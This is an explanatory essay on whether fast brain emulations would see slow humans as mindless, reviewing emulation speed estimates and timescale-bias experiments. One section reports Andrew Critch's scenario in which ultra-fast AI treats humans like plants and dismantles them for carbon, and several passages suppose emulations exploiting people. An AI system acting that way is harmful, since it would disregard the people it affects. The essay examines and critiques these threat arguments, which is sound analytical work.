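# Would fast brain emulations see slow humans as mindless?

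## Fast emulations and how slow people would look to them

A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, close enough to the original that it thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, economists and some neuroscientists discuss the idea, partly because an emulation could run at a different speed from the original brain. Its speed would depend on its hardware rather than on the chemistry of living cells, so on good enough hardware it might live through years while the people outside it live through a day.

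Psychology experiments published in 2007 suggested that people attribute less mind to things that move much faster or slower than humans do. An emulation is a copy of a person, so it would presumably have the same tendency. The worry is that a fast emulation would come to see biological humans, who think at ordinary speed, as little more than objects, and exploit them.

### Emulation and simulation

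*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "simulation" and "emulation", which many writers use interchangeably. It follows a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write convincingly in that person's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

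The worry that fast emulations would see slow people as mindless depends on emulations inheriting a quirk of human perception. An emulation would have the quirk if the original person did, because it would perceive through the same mechanisms. A program that only imitated the person's conversation might not have it.

At least, it would at the start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, points out that most demonstrations so far freeze the strengths of the connections between neurons, so the model can process information but can't learn. A frozen copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The emulations considered here live for years by their own count, so they must be able to learn, and they might also get used to their slow neighbours. Nobody can say yet how far they would adapt.

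A human brain emulation is probably a few decades off, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 16,000 identified cells and that people have fully corrected the computer's tracing of 104 of them.

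### Why software could outrun a brain

Most large brain models treat the brain as a network of neurons that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that a program repeats to simulate such a network. The program computes each neuron's new electrical state and notes which neurons have fired. Then it collects the spikes, sends them to the processors that hold the receiving neurons, and adds each spike's effect to its target after the right delay. Each cycle advances the model by a small time step, commonly a tenth of a millisecond.

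That calculation does not depend on clock time. If the hardware gets through ten thousand slices in half a second, the model has still had a full second of activity. Clock time therefore differs from subjective time, which is the time the mind living through it would count. The speed ratio is the number of times faster one mind runs than another. At a ratio of 1,000, the faster mind goes through 1,000 seconds of subjective time in one clock second.

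People who expect emulations to run enormously faster than humans often compare the speeds of processors and neurons, which don't tell us how fast a whole mind would run. A processor ticks a billion times a second or more and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times, which gives a ratio of ten million. If the hardware needed a thousand sequential steps to do the work of a single spike, that alone would reduce the ratio to 10,000.

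In practice, processors running these programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other processors, so data transfer limits speed more than arithmetic does. Schöfmann and colleagues got their best speed, 22.7 times real time, on four chips, the smallest number that could hold their model. Doubling the number of chips made room for a bigger network but slowed this model to at most 15.6 times real time.

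### How fast simulations run now

The figure of 22.7 is a record, set in October 2026, for the field's standard test case, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, with wiring data from rats and cats. In 2019 SpiNNaker, a computer designed for neural networks, could only just run it in real time. By 2023 a custom-built machine had reached 20 times real time, and neuroscientists who build such models hope for 100. Reaching 1,000 would require a further 44-fold gain, even for this small piece of tissue. The model's neurons are also very simple. They add up their inputs, leak a little charge, and fire when the total passes a threshold.

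A simulation of the fruit fly's wiring diagram also runs faster than real time, but only when few of its neurons are firing. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) also reports speedups of over 100 times, but these compare the chip with an older simulation program, not a real fly.

Larger or more detailed models run slower than real brains. In 2025 an American and Japanese team simulated an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and modelled each neuron's branches separately. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the supercomputer took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse activity. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), a press release for the project from the University of Electro-Communications, likens watching the model to watching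 biology in real time, but only as a figure of speech.

The gap is wider at human scale. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, and took 65 seconds to simulate each second of brain time. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since reached 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores, but they give no speed relative to a living brain. Their synapses are fixed, so the model cannot learn. Neither simulation models a particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class human-scale runs as tests of feasibility.

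Going from 65 times slower than life to 1,000 times faster would take a 65,000-fold improvement, even without the biological detail that a real emulation might need. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a single human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and reach a top speed of around five times real time. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", expects typical ones to run about a thousand times faster than people. Computers several decades from now could make him right, but his figure is a forecast about machines that do not exist. The difference between five and a thousand times real time matters a great deal for how people would look to emulations.

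### The worry in five steps

Mind attribution is judging that something has mental states, and to what degree. Psychologists commonly divide what people attribute into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Most of us would say a newborn has a large capacity to feel but hardly any to plan and act, and that a chess program has roughly the reverse. Seeming slow need not lower both judgments equally, since a person who seems unable to do anything may still seem able to suffer.

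Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as lacking human qualities. One familiar form is propaganda that likens people to vermin. Here, the quality in question is mainly having a mind, and people are compared to objects. Moral concern means giving weight to another's interests when deciding what to do. Someone can attribute a mind to a person without having moral concern for them. For example, a swindler has to attribute beliefs and hopes to his victim in order to swindle him.

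With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

Step 1: Emulations run far faster than biological humans.

Step 2: To minds running that fast, biological humans look almost still.

Step 3: Observers credit things that look still with less mind.

Step 4: Observers who credit something with less mind have less moral concern for it.

Step 5: Less moral concern makes exploitation easier.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can help predict whether emulations will be fast by measuring simulations, and economists can help by asking what speed anyone would pay for. The claim that people would look still to them rests mostly on arithmetic, plus some account of how and when an emulation would look at a person.

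Testing whether slowness makes something seem mindless requires experiments that vary only its speed. Ideally, some would use human figures, because viewers already know that humans have minds. Results from objects such as clocks would tell us little about how emulations would see slow people.

Studies that raise or lower mind attribution first and then measure concern can help test whether seeing less mind in someone reduces concern for them. A correlation is not enough, because people who have already decided to harm someone may afterwards convince themselves that the victim has less of a mind. The last step, from indifference to exploitation, needs evidence about behaviour and an account of who holds power over whom, because an indifferent group can exploit only those it has power over.

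No experiment has tested any of this on an emulation. The psychological evidence all comes from ordinary people, and it applies to emulations only to the extent that they stay psychologically human. The argument also needs all five steps to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any single step. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous steps hold, would give the whole argument about a one in three chance. Emulations might also exploit people for other reasons, such as greed, that don't depend on any of the five steps.

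### What a speed ratio does to a person

An event's duration multiplied by the speed ratio is how long it lasts for the faster mind, and a movement's speed divided by the ratio is how fast it looks. The table gives the results for a three-second spoken sentence, a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, and a day.

| Speed ratio | Three-second sentence | Walking pace looks like | One day lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
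| 5 | 15 seconds | 28 cm per second | 5 days |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 1.4 cm per second | about 3 months |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 1.4 mm per second | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | over 8 hours | 0.14 mm per second | 27 years |
| 10 million | about 11 months | 0.00014 mm per second | 27,000 years |

At a ratio of five, people would be tedious company but plainly in motion. At 1,000, they would look nearly still. A walker would appear to move about eight times faster than the tip of a ten-centimetre minute hand, which travels about 0.17 millimetres per second, and would take about six minutes to advance by the width of his shoulders. At 10,000, a brisk walk would slow to roughly the pace of the minute hand, which most people would call motionless until they looked away and back.

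As an emulation speeds up, it would lose the sound of people before the sight of them. Speech has most of its energy below about 8,000 vibrations per second. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, even the top of that range would be eight vibrations per subjective second, well under the roughly twenty at which human hearing begins. Unless a device shifted the pitch, a person talking live to an emulation with a human hearing range would seem silent as well as still.

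How a person looks to an emulation would also depend on the camera. A film camera takes 24 pictures a second, so at a ratio of 1,000 an emulation looking through one would get a new picture about every 42 subjective seconds. It would see a series of still images, whatever the person was doing. Smooth live vision at that ratio takes a specialist camera, such as the one the photographer Adam Magyar borrowed for his films, which shoots up to 100,000 frames a second according to *The aesthetics of sloooooow motion photography* (2014).

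### Critch's film and the replies to it

Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, uses one of Magyar's films to make an argument about fast minds. People kept asking him for a single story of how AI could go wrong, and when they got one, they would think of a way to avoid it and stop worrying. He now begins by showing them about thirty seconds of the film. Magyar used the high-speed camera from inside a subway train to film commuters on the platform as the train rolled into the station. In the film, the commuters look like statues sliding past.

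Critch puts the slowing at around 100 times, then asks his listener to imagine AI all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than us. He bases this figure on transistors, which he says can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire. Such AI would experience ten million subjective years for each of ours. To it, humans would be nearly stationary, like plants or rocks, and easy to take apart for fuel or carbon. He concludes that a digital civilization could very quickly arrive at a world with no humans left alive, and compares this to the little regard our civilization shows for plants, wildlife and insects.

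When a reader asked how often he had tried this, Critch estimated that he had done so with about thirty people, half of whom saw the film. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. Critch chose who saw the film and judged its effect from his impressions of the conversations, so this is weak evidence even that the film persuades people.

The film itself has problems. One commenter calculated from its filming speed of 1,300 frames a second and playback speed of 50 that it is slowed about 26 times. The train's stopping time supports this estimate, since the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds if the film were slowed 100 times, but in a more believable 4.6 seconds if it were slowed 26 times. Most of the people filmed were commuters already standing still as they waited for a train, which weakens any argument that the lower figure helps Critch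 because it might show that slowing people only 26 times makes them look like statues. Another commenter recommended a similar film in which a girl runs along the platform, because there the viewer can see how slow everything is.

The comparison with plants also involves more than speed. Plants have no brains, which gives people a reason to disregard them whether or not their slowness does. The wildlife and insects that Critch mentions are not slow. A fly, for example, is quicker than a human hand. If humans can disregard creatures that move at their own speed or faster, then slowness is not needed to explain the disregard, and the examples give little support to Step 3.

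Another complaint in the replies was that the film encourages people to imagine AI as a human mind running faster, when the more important differences may be in how an AI categorizes the world. That seems a fair criticism of how Critch used the film. It doesn't apply to emulations, which are human minds running faster, so his comparison fits them better than the AI systems he had in mind.

The most relevant objection came from commenters, who pointed out that a mind running a hundred times faster cannot do a hundred times as much in the physical world, because physical processes don't speed up with it. One gave the example of a military drone. Its new pilot may decide a hundred times faster, but kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so flying the drone a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy, and the drone wasn't built to withstand that. Machines,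 factories and chemical reactions also limit how fast a mind can get things done. So do people, since anyone who needs their cooperation must wait for them to decide.

Others answered that a fast mind could fill the waiting time by holding thousands of conversations at once. It could still give each its full attention and think over every sentence before replying. It would also benefit from leaving slow humans out of its plans wherever it could.

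As long as emulations need people for physical work, they have a practical reason to keep track of what people want and can do. This gives people some protection against emulations forgetting that they have minds, but much less against exploitation, since slave owners depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved.

### Watching people and reading them

Long waits would also reduce how often an emulation sees people. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed hired an electrician for an hour, that hour would last about six weeks for the emulation. It would probably send instructions, do other work, and read a report at the end rather than watch the electrician.

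An emulation reading a human's messages would not see the human move slowly. It would receive each message complete, with whatever intelligence went into it, but after a delay. At this speed ratio, a reply that took ten minutes to write would arrive after almost seven subjective days. People who wrote letters across oceans waited longer than that without concluding that their friends had no minds. Long delays may well make emulations impatient or lead them to think humans are not very useful. They might then neglect humans for reasons other than seeing them as mindless, and experiments on how fast things move do not bear directly on that possibility.

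An emulation can use recordings to avoid seeing people as motionless. It can let a camera run while someone speaks, wait out the fifty minutes, and play the sentence back at a speed that makes the voice, face and gestures seem normal. It could also slow itself down during a conversation, if its hardware allowed. Step 2 therefore holds only when an emulation watches live video while running at full speed, which it would usually have good reason to avoid because almost nothing happens.

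Some jobs, such as guarding a prison or steering a vehicle through a crowd, would require an emulation to watch people in real time. Its opinion of people could do the most harm in jobs like these.

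## The 2007 experiments on speed and attributed mind

The experiments drew on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Dennett argued that people readily see purpose in things that happen at about their own pace but tend to miss it in things that happen much more slowly, a bias he called "timescale chauvinism". He asked readers to imagine filming the quickest-witted person they knew at 30,000 frames a second and then showing the film at 30. Her best reply would come out so slowly that no one watching could tell she was clever. The film would run 1,000 times slower than life, which is also the speed ratio Hanson expects between emulations and people.

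Dennett also imagined Martians who had the same sorts of thoughts as us, but thousands or millions of times faster. We would seem to them about as stupid as trees, and they would be inclined to scoff at the idea that we had minds. The worry about fast emulations is the same. But Dennett was arguing about what can have a mind, and he thought the Martians would be wrong, because a mind only has to be quick enough for its surroundings, for instance to dodge a thrown stone. If he is right, a fast emulation would be wrong to take people's slowness as evidence of mindlessness, though it might do so anyway.

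Dennett said only that things must happen "at the right pace" for us to see them as having minds, and he had no measurements. The psychologists Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner turned this into a testable prediction. If people judge minds partly by speed, they should attribute most mind to things that move about as fast as humans, and less to anything slower or faster. The psychologists reported four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007). They found the predicted pattern and called it "timescale bias".

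### Animals, plants and a rock

In the first study, 240 students and passers-by rated how fast various things move and how much they appear to have a mind. The 22 things were humans, 17 other animals, three plants and a rock. Each person rated ten or eleven of them by marking a line 115 millimetres long. On the mind scale, humans averaged 108 millimetres, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6.

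Morewedge and colleagues then calculated the gap between each person's speed rating for a thing and their rating for humans. The bigger the gap in either direction, the less mind people attributed to the thing. The average correlation in the three groups of raters ranged from -0.44 to -0.63, where -1 would mean that attributed mind fell in a straight line as the gap grew.

Rocks and plants alone could produce much of that correlation, since they hardly move and have no brains. The psychologists therefore analyzed the animals separately. A curve with a single peak accounted for 37% of the differences in the animals' mind ratings, and a straight line for only 6%. So people did not simply attribute more mind to faster animals. An animal's brain weight did not predict its rating either.

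This is still a correlation across a small set of species that the psychologists picked by hand. Hummingbirds and houseflies are tiny as well as fast. Dogs and horses move at roughly our pace, but they also live with us. The result held when Morewedge and colleagues left out the group of animals that included the domestic ones, but size and closeness to humans could still explain some of it. To separate these from speed, researchers have to show people the same thing moving at different speeds.

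### Robots and action figures at three film speeds

The second study did this with nine short films, which 63 students watched. Four showed robots running, jumping, hammering a nail or finding their way across a room or rough ground. Dennett had produced the footage of three of these robots. Another film was a cartoon in which a rectangle seemed to follow a circle, and the other four were stop-motion films of action figures, including a plastic Godzilla.

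Each film came in three versions. The medium version matched the rhythm of an adult's walk. The slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and the fast versions at 2.5 to 8 times. Each student saw three films at each speed, with a different figure in every film. The students rated how conscious and how intelligent each figure seemed, how intentional its behaviour was, and how much it thought about what it was doing.

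The ratings were highest at medium speed. After accounting for some students giving higher ratings overall, speed explained about 15% of the variation. Which figure each student saw at each speed was random, so differences between the figures can't easily explain the result.

But changing the film speed also changed how long viewers watched and how smooth the motion looked. The fast films lasted three seconds on average, which gave viewers little time to form an opinion of the robot, while the slow ones lasted 88 seconds. The slow stop-motion films showed one frame a second, so they looked more like slide shows than slow movement, much like what an emulation would see through an ordinary film camera.

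### Pedestrians

The third study is the most relevant to emulations because the students judged human beings. Forty-nine students watched films of people walking among other pedestrians on a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The films played at their original speed, and the people in them walked at about 1.4 metres per second at the normal pace, 0.5 to 0.7 at the slow pace and 2.0 to 2.2 at the fast pace.

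The students believed the study was about first impressions. They rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed, and how much the walker appeared to have a mind. Those who walked at a normal pace got the highest ratings, and speed accounted for 26% of the variation. It still accounted for 18% when Morewedge and colleagues counted only the first film each student saw, so the students were not just comparing one walker with the next.

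So speed can affect how people rate the minds of other humans by a fair amount. But three of the four questions were about ability. When the psychologists left out the question about having a mind, the effect was almost the same size, so judgments of competence and intelligence were enough to produce it. They did not report the answers to the mind question separately. People may think a slow person less intelligent without doubting that he has thoughts.

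The four studies mostly measured agency and left out most of experience, including whether the target could feel pain or pleasure. This is a serious gap in the argument about emulations, because people may care more about whether someone can suffer than about how capable he seems.

Ratings peaked at normal speed in both the robot and pedestrian studies, but the robots and action figures got their lowest ratings when they moved fast, while the pedestrians got theirs when they walked slowly. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast machines may look automatic and very slow people inept. They also suggest that the difference may be due to the speeds they chose. If the slow films were further from normal speed than the fast ones, that alone would lower their ratings.

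The second suggestion doesn't easily fit the results. The slowest robot-study films were 14 times slower than normal and the fastest only eight times faster, yet the fast ones did worse. The suggestion fits better if distance from normal is measured as the difference in speed instead of the ratio, but then the slow pedestrians were only slightly further from normal than the fast ones. The slow pedestrians' disadvantage may not be real, though, because they did no worse than the fast ones when only each student's first film was counted. If it is real, it is bad news for biological humans, who would look to emulations like slow people and not like fast machines.

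### The blob on the street

In all three of these studies, the things that moved slowly were slow both in absolute terms and relative to people. The fourth study separated absolute speed from relative speed. Each of 94 students watched one version of a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozes down a city street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. Behind it, people jog, smoke and walk a dog.

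The blob moved the same way in every version, and only the people changed speed. In one version they moved at the same pace as the blob. In another they moved at a third of that speed, which made the blob look fast, and in another at 3.3 times that speed, which made it look slow. The students attributed the most mind to the blob when its pace matched the people's.

This rules out several explanations of the earlier results. All the students watched the blob for 35 seconds, so the length of the film was not responsible. They could follow its movements equally well, and the blob took the same time to reach and eat each object. The conditions differed in the blob's speed relative to the humans in the scene.

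The result is weak, however. The peak accounted for only 4% of the variation in ratings. Its test statistic (F = 3.85) gives a p-value of about .05, the conventional borderline for significance. If the people's speed made no difference, a peak or dip at least this large would still turn up about one time in twenty. A street full of fast joggers might also have affected the ratings by drawing attention away from the blob. The claim that relative speed matters more than absolute speed depends heavily on this one experiment, which is not enough to settle it.

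### Why speed would affect judgments of mind

Morewedge and colleagues offer two explanations for timescale bias. The first is that people work out what others are thinking when it is useful to do so. Guessing the intentions of something far too fast to catch or avoid is pointless, and a fixed rule such as "run away" works better. Something very slow is easy to outmaneuver, whatever it wants. The creatures worth predicting are those that move at about our speed, whose actions we can also learn to copy.

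On this account, a fast emulation could easily outmanoeuvre slow humans, so it would have little reason to think about what they want unless it needed them for physical work. Even that need would lead it to consider their minds only if people's willingness to see minds depends on what is useful to them now. If evolution instead left us with a rule of thumb that slow things can be ignored, an emulation might follow the rule even when it was harmful.

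Kseniya Zhuzha's *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011) describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people who were offered money for correctly predicting a robot's next action attributed more human-like mental states to it than people who were not. The result suggests that emulations might pay more attention to the minds of people they currently needed, but nobody has shown that such an incentive would overcome the effect of slowness.

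The second explanation is that people use themselves as the standard. They know their own minds better than anyone else's and attribute richer mental lives to those who resemble them, for example by moving at the same speed.

If the two explanations are about the viewer, they don't easily account for the blob study. A student watching the cartoon sat in the same chair and moved at the same pace whichever version was playing, and had no more chance of catching the blob in one than in another. Yet the ratings changed with the speed of the people in the background. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that the surroundings probably help to determine what counts as a normal speed, though they still expect viewers to be biased towards their own pace. They suggest that someone in a hurry may regard slower people in his way as mindless, while a tired person may think the same of someone who rushes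 past. They left the question of how much each influence matters to later research.

For her undergraduate thesis at Union College in New York State, Zhuzha tested whether viewers' own walking pace affects how much mind they attribute to others. She asked students to drop a questionnaire in a box down the hall and secretly timed their walk there and back. They then watched a film of someone walking at a slow, medium or fast pace and rated that person's mind on 19 questions about agency and experience. If people use their own pace as the standard, the students should have given higher ratings to walkers whose pace was closer to their own.

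Zhuzha found no timescale bias. Among the 64 students in her analysis, how closely a walker's speed matched the student's own made no detectable difference to the rating. On a scale of one to seven, the average ratings were 5.08 for slow walkers, 5.08 for medium and 5.14 for fast.

This was a small student project that no journal reviewed, and it tested only ordinary speeds. The slow walkers were only about 16% slower than the medium ones, so a real bias may have been too small to detect. The walkers in Zhuzha's films were also alone on the street, while the 2007 films included other pedestrians. She suggests that the slow and fast walkers in the 2007 films may have got lower ratings because they stood out from the crowd.

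### What standard an emulation would use

An emulation might judge people's speed against its own pace or against that of the people it remembers. The two standards would probably be about the same. The emulation would remember people walking at about 1.4 metres per second of its own subjective time, because those memories formed when the original brain ran at ordinary speed. If it had a virtual body, it would walk at about that speed itself. By either standard, a living pedestrian would be 1,000 times too slow at a speed ratio of 1,000.

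If the emulation instead judged speed against the other people in view, or against what it knows to be normal for biological humans, a pedestrian who kept up with the crowd would be moving at the right speed. The emulation might find him tedious, but it would not find his pace odd.

The 2007 studies cannot show which standard would prevail, because in all of them the viewers and the people on screen lived at the same speed. To distinguish the standards, a researcher would have to surround viewers with people moving at one speed, then have the viewers judge others moving at a different speed. Virtual reality might make that possible, at least for modest speed ratios.

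The speed that looks natural to people can also shift quickly towards the speed they have just been watching. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017) showed people film of walkers or runners. After 30 seconds of slow motion, film at normal speed looked too fast, and after 30 seconds of speeded-up film, it looked too slow.

An emulation whose job involved watching people in real time might adapt in the same way and stop noticing how slow they were. One that spent its time with other fast emulations would have no reason to adapt. But Mather and colleagues tested only five people in each experiment, and never slowed the films below about half normal speed. They also asked how fast the action looked, not how much mind the people in it had, so we can only guess whether attributed mind would recover along with perceived speed.

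### When everyone slows down together

A footnote in the 2007 paper comes closest to an emulation's view of a crowd. Morewedge and colleagues showed the blob cartoon films to 32 other people online to check that the people in the cartoon did not look strange when they moved faster or slower. These viewers rated how normal the cartoon people's movements looked, how fast the cartoon people moved and how much they appeared to have a mind.

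The viewers noticed the change in speed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the slow people at 2.7, the medium ones at 3.9 and the fast ones at 4.1. But they found the movements equally normal in all three films and attributed equal mind to the people in them. The psychologists reported this only to show that the films were suitable for the main experiment.

In the pedestrian study, one person walked more slowly than everyone around him. In the cartoon, all the people slowed down together, which is also how people would look to a fast emulation. If the footnote is right, slowness might lead observers to attribute less mind to a person only when others nearby are moving faster. That would be a much smaller problem than Dennett's Martians suggest.

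It also matters that the viewers could see they were looking at humans. People can judge a blob by little except its behaviour, so its speed may be an important clue to whether it has a mind. But they already know that humans have minds, and a human figure who moves slowly along with everyone else gives them no particular reason to change their view.

The evidence for this is very weak. With only about ten viewers per film, the test would miss an effect as large as the one in the pedestrian study roughly four times in ten, so finding no difference does not show that there was none. The slow people were also only three times slower than the medium-speed ones, and viewers could barely tell the medium and fast versions apart. Someone could cheaply repeat the test with a few hundred viewers and much slower figures, and we would learn more about emulations from that than from another study of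 robots.

Even if a larger study confirmed it, emulations would not always see a human alone. If a display showed several emulations, in virtual bodies, working at full speed beside live video of a human colleague, the human would be like the slow pedestrian, the only one moving slowly.

### From 14 times slower to 1,000

The slowest films in the four studies ran at 0.07 of normal speed, or about 14 times slower than normal. Hanson expects a speed ratio of 1,000, which is about 70 times larger. Those films also showed action figures rather than people. The slowest human walker moved at about a third of normal speed, so the ratio Hanson expects is more than 300 times larger than any slowdown the psychologists tested with real people.

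The peak they found can't be used to predict what happens across that gap. With only three speeds, the statistical test for a peak checks little more than whether the middle speed scored higher than the average of the other two. It can't show whether ratings keep dropping or level off as things get slower. Extending the curve to slower speeds would eventually predict less than no mind, which is meaningless.

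The answer also depends on whether viewers respond to the share of normal speed that is missing or to the ratio between the two speeds. A figure moving 14 times slower than normal has lost 93% of its speed, and one moving 1,000 times slower has lost 99.9%. If viewers respond to the missing share, the slowest films already covered most of the possible range, and a fast emulation would not judge people much more harshly than the students judged the action figures. If they respond to the ratio, these studies tested nothing close to the emulation's case.

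The 2007 paper doesn't show how much mind the slow pedestrians seemed to have, because Morewedge and colleagues converted the ratings in their last three studies into scores that show only whether a target was above or below average. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, who think the effect has more to do with liking than with mind, showed the same pedestrian films to other students and published the unconverted ratings in *Timescale Halo* (2014). On a seven-point scale, the students gave slow walkers 5.16 for being conscious and normal walkers 5.24. Slow walkers scored lower on some other qualities, such as planning (4.12 against 4.98), but on average the students still saw them as having minds.

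People look at still photographs every day without concluding that those in them are mindless, because they know what a photograph is. An emulation would likewise know that a person slowed 1,000 times was alive and thinking slowly, even though his movement would be very hard to see. This knowledge doesn't remove the bias entirely, since the students surely knew that the slow pedestrians had minds and still gave them lower ratings. But it probably limits how far the ratings can fall.

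The experiments are a better guide to slower emulations. The top speed estimated in the forum memo, around five times real time, is within the range of the robot films and not far beyond that of the pedestrian films. If an emulation running at that speed had the same bias and judged people against its own pace, it would most likely think the people it watched were rather dim.

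## Later studies: less mind, or less liking?

The students in the 2007 pedestrian study rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed. These words are all compliments, so students who disliked people with an odd walk would have given them low marks, whatever they thought about the walkers' minds.

Hernandez and colleagues, including Jesse Preston, who had worked on the original experiments, tested this possibility in 2014. They suspected a halo effect, which is the tendency to let a general liking for someone colour judgments of that person's other qualities. Mock jurors, for example, give lighter sentences to good-looking defendants. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a "timescale halo", in which viewers prefer people who move at an ordinary speed and therefore rate them higher on everything else.

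### Using bad traits to separate mind from liking

If ordinary-speed walkers seem to have more mind, viewers should think them better at both planning and scheming, since both take thought. If viewers merely like these walkers more, they should think them better at planning but less scheming, since scheming is a bad trait. Hernandez and colleagues asked about both good and bad traits to tell the two explanations apart.

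In a pilot study, 51 students watched the 2007 pedestrian films and rated how capable each walker was of 11 things, such as being rational or deceptive. On the eight good traits, ordinary walkers averaged 4.89 out of 7, fast walkers 4.68 and slow walkers 4.22. On the three bad traits, ordinary walkers averaged the lowest, at 4.34, while fast and slow walkers both averaged almost 4.7.

Three bad traits are too few to rely on, especially since students' answers about them didn't agree well with one another. The main study therefore used 16 traits and 96 new students. The table shows the average for each group of four traits, calculated from the paper's ratings.

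| Traits | Slow | Ordinary | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever, creative, imaginative, smart | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Critical, deceptive, fault-finding, scheming | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Compassionate, helpful, loyal, patient | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Irritable, jealous, lonely, nervous | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Overall, ordinary walkers again scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. They scored lowest for scheming, at 3.92, compared with 4.11 for slow walkers and 4.47 for fast walkers. If moving at an ordinary speed made people seem to have more mind of every kind, ordinary walkers should have scored highest for scheming.

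The evidence is less clear for slow walkers, who matter most here. Fast walkers produced nearly all of the difference in the table's second row. Slow walkers scored about the same as ordinary ones on the bad traits that require thinking, whereas a strong halo would have made them look clearly worse. In the pilot, they also seemed much less capable of paying attention (4.18 against 5.04). So the students may have thought slow people were both less likeable and slightly worse at thinking.

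The two studies also used different questions. Participants in the pilot rated how capable walkers were of each thing, while those in the main study rated, for instance, how compassionate walkers were. Someone can be capable of scheming and never do it, so a low score for scheming in the main study doesn't mean that participants thought the person lacked the mind for it. The pilot is therefore the more direct test of attributed mind, though it was smaller.

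Still, the main study's ratings would make little sense if slow walkers had seemed mindless. Their highest trait score was 5.31, for being lonely, and only something with a mind can be lonely.

### How much of the effect runs through liking

Hernandez and colleagues also asked the students in the main study how positive or negative they felt towards each walker. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between odd speed and trait ratings liking accounted for.

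They first measured how much faster or slower than normal each walker seemed. They then estimated how much less students liked walkers as that difference grew, and how much the trait ratings changed with liking when the difference stayed the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the difference's effect on the ratings that occurs through liking. Dividing that part by the whole effect gives liking's share.

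Liking accounts for 63% of the tendency to rate people who move at odd speeds higher on bad traits, but only 22% of the tendency to rate them lower on good ones. Hernandez and colleagues count both results in favour of the halo. But participants in the 2007 studies were asked about good qualities, and liking leaves 78% of that effect unexplained. Some of the remainder may be liking that a single question failed to capture, and some may be a real difference in how capable the walkers seemed.

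A mediation analysis also can't show which judgment came first. Students may have thought slow walkers less intelligent because they disliked them, or the reverse. The percentages could be the same either way.

A better test would vary how likeable someone is and see whether people attribute more or less mind to them. Zhuzha describes an experiment in which Kozak and colleagues did this by giving people more or less flattering descriptions of a character. People attributed more thought and intention to the likeable character, but no more emotion. This suggests that liking can affect attributed agency. If so, the halo and the original timescale bias are not strict alternatives, since an emulation might think less of slow people's minds because it dislikes them.

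### Pain and pleasure

The 2007 experiments left out pain and pleasure, but the pilot study asked about both. These are the average ratings for consciousness and the two feelings:

| How capable the walker is of | Slow | Ordinary | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being conscious | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Feeling pain | 5.06 | 4.86 | 4.82 |
| Feeling pleasure | 4.04 | 4.94 | 4.41 |

The students thought slow people were no less able to suffer and, if anything, slightly more able. This is the most reassuring result so far for biological humans.

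However, each row is a single question answered by 51 students. The difference in the pain ratings is well within what chance could produce, and a study this small could easily miss a real drop of a third of a point. Slow walkers might also score highly because someone shuffling along a busy pavement at half a metre per second may look ill or injured, which would make viewers think of pain. A person slowed 1,000 times would look more like a statue than like someone ill or injured.

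The pleasure ratings are less comforting. Slow walkers scored almost a full point below ordinary ones, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. Their pain ratings didn't drop as well, as they should have if slow people had seemed to feel less in general. The halo explains this better, since it would lower ratings of something good, like pleasure, but not of something bad, like pain. An emulation that saw people this way might take care not to hurt them, yet see little point in giving them anything they would enjoy.

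### What Zhuzha's thesis adds

The halo studies reused the 2007 films. Zhuzha made her own, in which everyone walked at an ordinary speed, and found no timescale bias.

Her study was small, but probably large enough to detect an effect like the original one. If walking speed had mattered as much as it did in the first films the 2007 students saw, a study with 64 students would have detected it about nine times in ten. The narrow range of speeds is a more likely reason for the null result. This suggests that the bias is weak or absent for everyday differences in pace.

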